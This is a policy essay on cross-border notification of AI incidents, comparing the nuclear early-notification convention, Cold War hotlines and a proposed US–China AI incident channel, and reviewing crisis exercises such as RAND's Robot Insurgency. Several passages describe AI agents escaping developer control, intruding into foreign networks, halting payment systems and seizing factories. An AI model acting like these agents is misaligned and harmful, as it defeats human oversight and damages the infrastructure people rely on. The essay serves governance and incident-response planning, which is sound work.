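Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell other countries. On Monday morning, the chemist Cliff Robinson set off a radiation alarm when he walked past a detector at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. He then found radioactive material on the shoes of workers coming in from outside.

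The plant's managers at first suspected a leak of their own and sent most of the staff home. Measurements elsewhere in Sweden soon showed the same contamination. The mix of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor rather than a nuclear bomb, and the wind had come from the south-east. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences admitting that there had been an accident.

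Within a day, Sweden had worked out what had happened and roughly where from samples of its own air and soil. It had also ruled out the most dangerous explanation, a nuclear explosion, without Moscow's help. In August, Soviet experts gave a surprisingly detailed account of the accident at a meeting in Vienna, but they put most of the blame on the operators and played down faults in the reactor's design.

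### What the nuclear convention requires

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it entered into force a month later. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, had already published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985. The convention has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

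The duty applies if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It covers private operators as well as the state's own reactors. The state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather and the protective measures it is taking, and answer further questions promptly. Each party names a contact point.

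The convention leaves several gaps. The state where the accident happened judges for itself whether the release could be significant abroad, and the text sets no numerical threshold. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. The convention gives no one the right to inspect the site and sets no penalty for failing to report. Independent measurement can evidently locate a source without the state responsible admitting to the release. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. An international team concluded in 2019 that the cloud had most likely come from Mayak, a Russian site that reprocesses nuclear fuel, which Russia has always denied.

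### How far the comparison carries to AI

Scientists can study a virus or a radioactive cloud wherever it arrives. Thai laboratories confirmed a COVID-19 case on 13 January 2020 without a sample from Wuhan. But foreign scientists could identify the virus and still not establish how the outbreak began. A WHO team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 asked for raw data on 174 of the first patients and received only summaries. An AI incident resembles the search for COVID-19's origin more than the detection of fallout at Forsmark. State A can see that its payments have halted but not what task the agents were given, which may be recorded only on a firm's servers in State B. It might miss a less disruptive intrusion altogether.

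That weakens the incentive to report. In the model above, with a 20 percent chance of discovery, a state loses an average of 3 by staying silent and 8 by reporting. Harsher penalties for concealment would have a limited effect, since they apply only if someone finds out. Treating prompt reports leniently works better. If governments agreed to do this and *R* fell to 3, a state would lose 1 by reporting and an average of 1.6 by staying silent. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a treaty on AI incidents would have to protect reporting states more reliably than the health regulations protected South Africa.

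The two treaties also assume that the government of the state of origin knows what has happened. Soviet ministries ran the reactor at Chernobyl, and hospitals in most countries report to a health authority. But AI developers are mostly private companies, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that companies now decide how, when and what to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, reports that California officials said even the Hugging Face break-in did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A treaty would therefore need a domestic law that requires developers to report incidents to their own government. Without one, B could honestly say that it had nothing to report, much as Beijing's deadline did not start before the news reached it from Wuhan.

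Recognising the event is also difficult. A laboratory can test for smallpox, but no test shows that a developer has lost control of a system. Gomez and colleagues give a short list of AI events that need immediate escalation, modelled on the diseases that are always notified. They also describe the EU's more measurable rules for banks, which treat a computer failure as serious when it passes certain thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or effects in two member states. State A's halted payments would pass several of these thresholds by the second day. An agent that had only broken out of a test would pass none, so a treaty would need both a list of events and a set of thresholds. The nuclear convention is a useful precedent because it applies as soon as a release is likely.

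### Secrets in a notification

Developers and armed forces would object that a notification could reveal how a model works or what it can do. Health reporting has had a milder version of this problem. Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories in 2007, because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. For AI, the objection is weakened because most of what an affected state needs first has little to do with a model's design. The table adapts the nuclear convention's list of what a notification should contain to an AI incident.

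| Nuclear convention | Equivalent for an AI incident | Would it reveal a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Time, exact location and nature of the accident | When the agents acted, from which machines and against which systems | Rarely |
| Facility or activity involved | The model, and whether it was in a test, in training or in commercial use | Perhaps, if the model is unreleased |
| Cause and likely development | Why the safeguards failed, and whether agents are still running | Often, as regards the safeguards |
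| Characteristics of the release | How many agents there were, and what they took or changed | Passwords and security flaws would need protection |
| Protective measures | Which accounts the firm has closed, and which addresses to block | Hardly ever |

OpenAI could have told Australia most of this in August, when its security team recorded the Medicare access. The company later published the agent's task without any obvious harm to its business. A treaty could limit the first message to times, machines, targets and containment, and leave the cause for a confidential follow-up. The nuclear convention already lets a state mark information as confidential.

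Military AI systems are a harder case because their owners may want to hide that they exist, as the Soviet government hid the weapons programme that caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Governments would probably make reports about such systems voluntary, as they did for nuclear weapons accidents. B could then avoid the duty to report by calling an agent military, but it would be admitting that the agent was its own, which is significant under the law of state responsibility.

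Disease reporting rules allow three days for assessment and notification. That is tolerable when an infection takes days to pass from one person to the next, but AI agents could do all their damage in that time. A treaty on AI incidents would have to require a minimal warning within an hour or so, even though much of it might prove wrong.

### Proposals for an AI notification treaty

No treaty of this kind yet binds any government. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that includes incident reporting procedures. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) proposes a framework centred on the United Nations and cites both the health regulations and the nuclear convention. The conference is based in Beijing, and researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University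 of Cambridge led the work. The report does not state Chinese policy, but it suggests that both Chinese and Western experts find the comparison with disease and nuclear accident reporting reasonable.

In *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), Chatham House doubts that governments will agree on much before a crisis. It cites Chernobyl as a failure that made agreement possible, and recommends having texts ready for the next one. International organisations could prepare some of these without a treaty, and Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office on Digital and Emerging Technologies write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. The history of the nuclear convention supports this advice, since the IAEA's guidelines were already a year old when the Chernobyl reactor exploded. However, an agreement reached after the first disaster comes too late to help the state that suffers it.

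Sceptics dispute the whole nuclear comparison. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) stresses that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons, and that fear of nuclear war drove the early agreements. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports another objection, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that summits and scientific reports can build agreement over time. It adds that the IAEA's first inspection rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and expanded later.

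Most of the debate about international AI agreements concerns inspections and limits on what states may build. A duty to notify other states of an incident demands much less. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on the day it opened for signature, while they still disagreed about how many warheads each should have. It didn't require either of them to close a reactor. A stronger objection to an AI version than rivalry between states is that a state could sign it, fail to report an incident and not be caught.

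Recent steps are more modest than a treaty. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission backed shared reporting of serious safety incidents, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot, described in EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Governments, businesses and other users of AI would report failures and near misses, as airlines do. Participants would first agree on categories and then test secure ways to exchange the reports. Reports from users could reveal incidents that a developer has missed or withheld, so the plan roughly resembles the WHO's use of unofficial sources. Finland and Norway promised talks between experts but gave no timetable, and nobody has yet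 agreed to run the pilot.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) came out of a meeting on 9 November. Nine governments and nine companies signed it, including OpenAI and Hugging Face. They committed to sharing information and giving early warning, and saw value in timely reports of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", including reports from one government to another. They agreed only to explore whether a permanent arrangement would help. The declaration sets no deadline and names no office to receive reports.

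Neither the United States nor China signed the September call or the Paris declaration, so neither document would cover an incident that began in one country and did harm in the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans in September for a separate incident line with Beijing.

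## Hotlines and the US–China channel for AI incidents

The incident line that Washington proposed to Beijing in September 2026 resembles direct links that rival governments have set up since 1963. A government can use such a line to quickly and privately send a statement or question to officials on the other side who can act on it.

In the hypothetical case, AI agents in state B have halted state A's payment clearing. B could use a hotline to warn A which systems the agents are trying to reach, and A could ask what B knows before judging B's intentions. B could say that nobody in its government ordered the halt. The two sides could also coordinate, for example by agreeing who shuts down which machines and who preserves the logs.

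A hotline needs someone on duty at both ends at all hours who can understand the message. The duty officers need standing authority to reply and a way to reach people who can order a firm to stop its agents. They also have to be sure who is calling. During the terrorist attacks on Mumbai in November 2008, a man posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. An AI system that imitates voices would make such a hoax easier. AI agents that had broken into a ministry's email could write from a genuine address, so the hotline should run on a separate network, with codes agreed in advance. Regular drills would show whether these arrangements work.

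### The lines between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to encode, send and translate. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that a bicycle messenger from a telegraph company collected his coded cables. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of popular imagination. It carried encrypted messages in the sender's language, so translators could work carefully and leaders had time to think. Operators tested the line every hour, often with passages from literature.

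A hotline can carry threats as well as reassurance. American and Soviet leaders exchanged about twenty messages on theirs during the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American carrier aircraft heading towards the ship were going only to investigate, since Soviet officers might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. Two days later, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved warships closer to the Syrian coast.

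In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The owner of the weapon had to make every effort to render it harmless. Both governments also had to report unidentified objects on their missile warning systems, and either could ask the other to explain a puzzling event. An AI agreement could use much of this text, since it covers unexplained incidents and requires the owner to stop the danger. But governments own their nuclear weapons and know where they are, while B may not know that the firm's agents exist.

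The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with more frequent and less dangerous events. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, pointing guns and sometimes colliding. The agreement banned simulated attacks, set rules for signals and manoeuvres, and had naval officers meet every year to review complaints. The meetings continued through most of the tense years of the 1980s, when the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s. Other changes in the two navies may have contributed, but the agreement gave officers a routine for discussing near collisions before national leaders had to get involved.

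Washington and Moscow extended this approach to computer networks in June 2013. They agreed to exchange technical warnings, to send urgent questions about cyber incidents through their existing nuclear risk reduction centres, and to set up a telephone line between the White House and Russia's Security Council. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia's reply was noncommittal. By then, emails that Russian hackers had stolen from the Democratic Party had been public for three months. The link worked, but the Americans used it late and in response to a deliberate operation that Russia had little reason to admit. A government would have more reason to answer if one of its companies had lost control of an AI agent.

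### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed there with 24 people on board. American diplomats telephoned Chinese officials for hours without getting an answer, although a direct line between the two presidents had existed since 1998.

On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China declined. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation.

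China's silences in 2001 and 2023 probably had different causes. In 2001, officials may have lacked the authority to speak until their leaders had settled on a position, a problem that a standing instruction to acknowledge every call might have solved. In 2023, the ministry refused as a protest, and more staff or practice would not have changed that. Chinese analysts have long argued that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. That objection is weaker for AI incidents, because runaway American AI agents could just as well end up in Chinese networks.

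A closer precedent is from September 2015, when Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to set up a hotline for problems with those requests. The ministerial talks that oversaw the arrangement lapsed after 2017, so an AI channel that depends on regular high-level meetings could also lapse.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

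President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, where he and China's leader agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Both sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

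The proposal covered only incidents that count as national security threats, but Bessent seems to have had loss of control in mind. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), a report on the planned talks in Shenzhen, listed out-of-control agents among the main risks on which the two sides hoped to reach a common understanding.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published the results late on 25 September in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese foreign ministry followed with *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the passages on AI from the White House and China's State Council, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

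| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government used "AI" in its own text. If American officials took "SI incident" to mean only incidents involving the most advanced models, China would count an ordinary agent stopping a payment system as an incident, but the United States would not. Neither government has said it reads the term so narrowly, but they could remove the doubt by agreeing on a definition.

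The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They have not explained which line they would use if a military AI agent went out of control.

### How the two governments describe its purpose

Chinese officials present the channel as one part of a wider effort. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). That phrase fits a criminal's use of AI better than it fits an AI agent acting without anyone's direction. In October he called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, 2026,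 *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts...*).

On 28 September a journalist asked Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether China was moving towards the American preference for a limited arrangement about AI safety and alerts. Guo replied that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Sputnik, *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制*, 2026).

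American officials have almost the opposite worry. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an unofficial Chinese commentary on the US–China AI talks, argues that the main unsettled question is who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security. It says China wants reciprocity so that Washington cannot set the threshold alone. It also notes that the Manhattan talks began two days after CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. Neither government has connected the two events, and American officials could have planned the proposal long before the report.

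### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides, through the dialogue, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command of the technology. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either nation could "promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models", in the paraphrase of Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). This describes a call from the state of origin to the affected state. State A, as the affected state, would need to call to ask about an agent it had found in its own networks, and it is unclear whether it could use the channel for that.

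Shi and Liu (2026) covered the same speech for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They mentioned the dialogue and its aim of preventing misunderstandings, but not the alert channel.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such a rule could reduce the risk that a military system starts a major operation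 without orders, but it would not cover a private firm's AI agents.

Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions the incident channel or a separate session of the dialogue. Two days before the meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for such a session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had expected the meeting to advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have counted as the November exchange. Officials may also have met privately, or the exchange may have been delayed. There is no public sign that the governments settled how the channel would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

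### What the channel still lacks

The first gap is the lack of a clear threshold for using the channel. It is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The national security test in the American proposal would probably have excluded the Medicare access, in which an agent took mostly statistics. It might also have excluded the first days of the Hugging Face break-in, when nobody yet knew whose agents were involved or how far they had got. A threshold based on an observable event, such as an agent entering a foreign network without permission, would be easier to apply.

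The governments have not said who will staff the channel either. A treasury secretary negotiated it for the United States, and Huxiu found no Chinese body that had clearly taken responsibility for it. Whoever answers will need quick access to developers and cyber security agencies, which a finance or foreign ministry may not have.

The recipient's obligations are also unknown. At a minimum, the governments could agree that a duty officer will acknowledge every message within half an hour, even if there is nothing to add. A duty to investigate and stop the agents would be more useful, but each government would first have to know that it could make its own companies comply.

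### How much the channel should cover

When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes this mismatch to the two sides' different aims. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship. If the same happened on an incident hotline, an American engineer might report an AI agent's internet addresses to a Chinese diplomat who did not know what to do with them.

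The simplest design is a narrow alert line with no regular talks behind it. The two governments could set it up quickly, and it would commit them to little. But a line alone would not remove the risk that one side misreads a technical event as an attack. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that this could happen because the governments lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

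A voluntary channel would be better if it accepted calls about any incident and both states agreed that a call implies nothing about blame. Excluding incidents attributed to a state would keep accusations off the line, which would make it easier for engineers to talk frankly. But when A most needs to call, it does not know whether B's government is responsible. The exclusion would also help a saboteur, because state C could close the line by planting evidence that pointed to B's intelligence service.

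A broader design would make the line part of a regular dialogue in which officials agree on definitions, compare testing methods and rehearse. The Institute for Security and Technology tends to favor this design. Kelly and colleagues think Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Brookings adds that the two governments need to settle how to approach open-source models and China's access to American models, and how the dialogue relates to chip export controls. These are among the most contentious subjects between the two countries, and a dispute over chips could end the talks. China suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. It resumed them only after Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2023.

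The most durable arrangement would probably combine a regular dialogue with a hotline that does not depend on it. Officials could use the dialogue to improve the definitions each year, as the naval officers did with their rules. Duty officers would keep staffing the hotline even if ministers stopped meeting.

### Silence, lies and secrets

China's record suggests that it may not answer a hotline call. Regular test calls can't prevent a deliberate refusal, but they make an unanswered call easier to interpret. A could infer very little from silence on a line that nobody had ever tested. If B's duty officer had answered every test for a year and then failed to answer a real call, A could rule out an empty office and would have more reason to suspect B. B would know this, so it would have a stronger reason to answer.

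B could also lie. Shortly before the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet intelligence officer, Georgi Bolshakov, privately assured the president's brother that Moscow was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. Sending a claim privately doesn't make it more reliable, but B can include details that A can check. If B says the firm has shut down the agents but A's engineers still see commands arriving, A will know within minutes that B is lying or mistaken.

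A harder objection is that the two governments would reveal their weaknesses to a rival. A would be telling B that it had detected the agents, and perhaps that it could not stop them. If the agents were still hidden in A's networks, A might prefer to say nothing and watch them for a while, but it would lose that reason for silence once payments had stopped and everybody knew. B would be admitting that one of its leading firms had lost control of its agents. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could get in the way. Times and internet addresses would be enough for a first message.

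### Governments outside the channel

A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in the Medicare case. An AI incident could affect any country with a computer network, and most countries have no direct line to either capital for such incidents.

The closest thing to a general solution is a UN directory of contact points for serious cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024. Each participating state may name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and more than 100 states have joined. The UN secretariat sends regular test messages to check that the contacts respond. Participation is voluntary, and a state that receives a real message has no duty to act on it. The directory does not mention AI agents specifically, but a break-in to a foreign network by an AI agent is a cyber incident like any other intrusion. Smaller states could at least use the directory to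 find out whom to call in the other country.

The United States and China both joined the consensus that created the directory. The directory fits Beijing's preference for working through the UN, and a list of telephone numbers falls far short of the global governance that Washington rejects. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed international rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Adding an AI contact to each country's entry might therefore be possible even while the two governments disagree about almost everything else in AI governance.

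Companies as well as states signed the Paris declaration of November 2026. If a signatory company's agents enter another country's systems, the company has promised early warning, and it could contact that country without waiting for its own government. The UN directory doesn't provide for this because it lists only states. But the declaration names no office to receive warnings, so a company might again send one to a general inbox. The signatories could ask each government for a single address that is monitored day and night, and publish the list.

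The Institute for Security and Technology has a more ambitious project, CATALINK, for a resilient global communications system to prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. A link shared by many governments would also let A, B and C see the same message, which could make it harder for C to tell A and B different stories.

### A first message from B to A

Suppose that the firm notices on the first afternoon what its agents are doing and calls B's government. B's duty officer might send A the following message:

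> This is message 1, priority immediate, sent at 15.40 by the duty officer of B's national incident centre. Today's code is attached. AI agents run by a private company in B are sending commands to your payment clearing system. The company told us at 15.05. We do not yet know why they are doing this. So far we have found no sign that any part of our government ordered it. We are still checking, and will correct this statement if it proves wrong. The company has begun to shut the agents down and expects to finish by 16.30. There may be copies elsewhere. We attach the addresses we know, so that you can block them now. Police are on their way to the data centre and will cut its power if the shutdown fails. They have no other task there. We have ordered the company to keep all its records. Please send us the exact times and source addresses of three commands you have received, so that we can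 look for them in the logs. We will write again at 16.30, whether or not we have news.

B does not call the incident an accident, because after 35 minutes it cannot know that. Its denial is cautious for the same reason. B's own agencies may be misleading its leaders, as Boris Yeltsin believed the KGB had done over Sverdlovsk, and a flat denial that B later had to withdraw would make everything else it said less credible. B also leaves out any suspicion of C, because an accusation without evidence would sound like an excuse.

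Like Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, the sentences about the police explain activity that the other side might see and misread. A's intelligence services may notice vehicles gathering around the building and wonder whether B is protecting the operation or destroying evidence.

A can test much of the message within the hour. Its engineers can compare the attached addresses with their own records and see whether the commands stop at about half past four. Because B asks for only three commands, A can also withhold the rest and check later whether the firm's logs contain them. A's duty officer can reply without accepting B's explanation. The reply need only acknowledge the message, include the three commands and say when A will write next.

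## What officials did in crisis exercises

No government is known to have received a message like the one from B. The closest evidence of how officials would react comes from tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts play ministers or agency heads and discuss a written scenario that the organisers reveal in stages. These exercises can show which questions stop experienced people from reaching a decision. But the groups are small and the organisers choose the scenario, so the exercises can't show how often governments would make a particular choice. They also can't show what a president would do, because the players don't risk losing an election or a war.

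### Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise deals most directly with a loss-of-control incident. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. Each run took two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players in total, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official and eleven analysts, and the fourth had only officials.

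The players acted as the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet members and agency heads that advises the US president on national security. In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

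In every run, the players discussed who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. Their preferred response depended on the answer.

| Suspected culprit | Preferred response | Part that China would play |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
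| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Close partner |

The players thought the United States could not both mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask it for deep cooperation against a rogue AI. The order matters too, because Chinese leaders who had just watched American forces move towards Taiwan would have little reason to trust a request for help a week later.

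The organisers had put attribution on the agenda, so the players were likely to discuss it. The conflict between the plans is more informative, because it follows from what each plan requires and would probably arise in a real crisis too.

The players also worried about further attacks. They said that not knowing whether more would come would push them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive steps. In the invented case, the agents are still sending commands to A's clearing system, so A's ministers would feel this pressure from the first hour.

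### Steps that do not depend on the culprit

The players named three "no-regret" responses, suitable whoever had caused the attack:

- Strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems.
- Isolate data centres that the attacker may have compromised.
- Make plans to neutralise robots, drones and autonomous vehicles that could become dangerous.

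Isolating a data centre cuts off customers who have nothing to do with the incident, and the players wanted to know how much social and economic harm their emergency measures would do. In every run, they questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

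The players' list should arguably have included a question to China. The scenario included similar attacks worldwide, so Chinese officials might have had useful evidence from their own networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted a back channel to Beijing, but in connection with the second turn, when they already knew that a rogue AI was responsible. It would have been more useful a week earlier, when China's answer could have helped them decide whom to blame.

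### What the players lacked

The players wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, find out who owned it, and judge whether it had done harm by accident or on purpose. They were unsure whether the government should build this capability itself or rely on partnerships with AI companies. They also wanted to be able to shut down particular machines. Some of these would be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to help.

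Other gaps concerned the country's ability to keep functioning. One group said a rogue AI as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet network, so the government would need a separate way to communicate. Players also asked for backups for finance, food and health care, and for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. Above all, they wanted a response plan written in advance, which they thought the United States lacked.

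The players had few good ideas for fighting the agents. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. A government that used such a weapon on a data centre abroad would be responding to an accident with an attack. Two groups also disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some players wanted them to, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery or make the damage worse.

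### When the organisers supply the answer

Between the two turns of RAND's exercise, the organisers solve the players' hardest problem by confirming, after a week, that uncontrolled agents carried out the attack. A real government might wait much longer for confirmation. The United States took almost eight months to publicly accuse Russia of the NotPetya attack, and showing that no state had set a group of agents loose could be harder than identifying a state's hackers.

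In the second turn, players in all four runs considered international cooperation vital, including with China. This is good evidence of what officials would want once they knew the cause, but it does not show whether they would believe what they were told about the cause, or whether they could still cooperate after a week of suspicion. RAND plans to vary the scenario, for instance by letting players attribute the attack quickly. A variation in which the explanation comes from Beijing and players must decide whether to believe it would be at least as useful.

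In an April 2025 exercise in Washington, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference followed, along with a possible Chinese breakthrough to AI with human-level general abilities. This is closer to A's position, where an accident and sabotage are both plausible. Some participants played the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China. The institute lists questions the teams struggled with, such as how to verify the intelligence and what response would be proportionate, but doesn't report what they decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these situations.

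Another role-play assumed the opposite, that the harm really was an accident. It took place in a series of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts with close government ties. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an algorithm's error caused one imaginary country's weapon to hit a plane and kill a pilot from the other. The participants had to show that nobody had intended the death. They quickly concluded that neither side would be believed in a relationship as tense as the one between the United States and China.

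The participants then discussed what could make such a claim credible. A former senior US official who took part said that a country would need to have worked extensively on safety standards and transparency before the accident. Neither country was likely to let the other lead an investigation into its weapons, so the experts began to draft standards for investigations after an accident. These were meant to let the other side trust that someone would find the cause and keep the weapon out of use until it was fixed. This account relies on one anonymous American, who also described the exercise as an eye-opener for the Chinese, and Chinese participants might remember it differently.

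State B would face the same difficulty over the firm's agents. The firm's logs would be more convincing if A already knew how the firm kept them and who could alter them. B could explain this to A long before an incident.

### Games in which doubt slowed the response

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran three games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States and published the results in September 2025 in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri. Players from government, industry, universities and think tanks acted as cabinet members. At the end of each game, CSIS asked them whether the country was at war.

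| Suspected state | Attack | State of the evidence | "Are we at war?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Days of winter blackouts, with a few indirect deaths | Two security firms disagree, and US intelligence has no view yet | 6 yes, 4 no |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago, with tens of deaths | Intelligence agencies blame China with low confidence | 9 yes, 2 no |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam, with thousands of deaths | Intelligence agencies blame Iran with high confidence | All but one yes |

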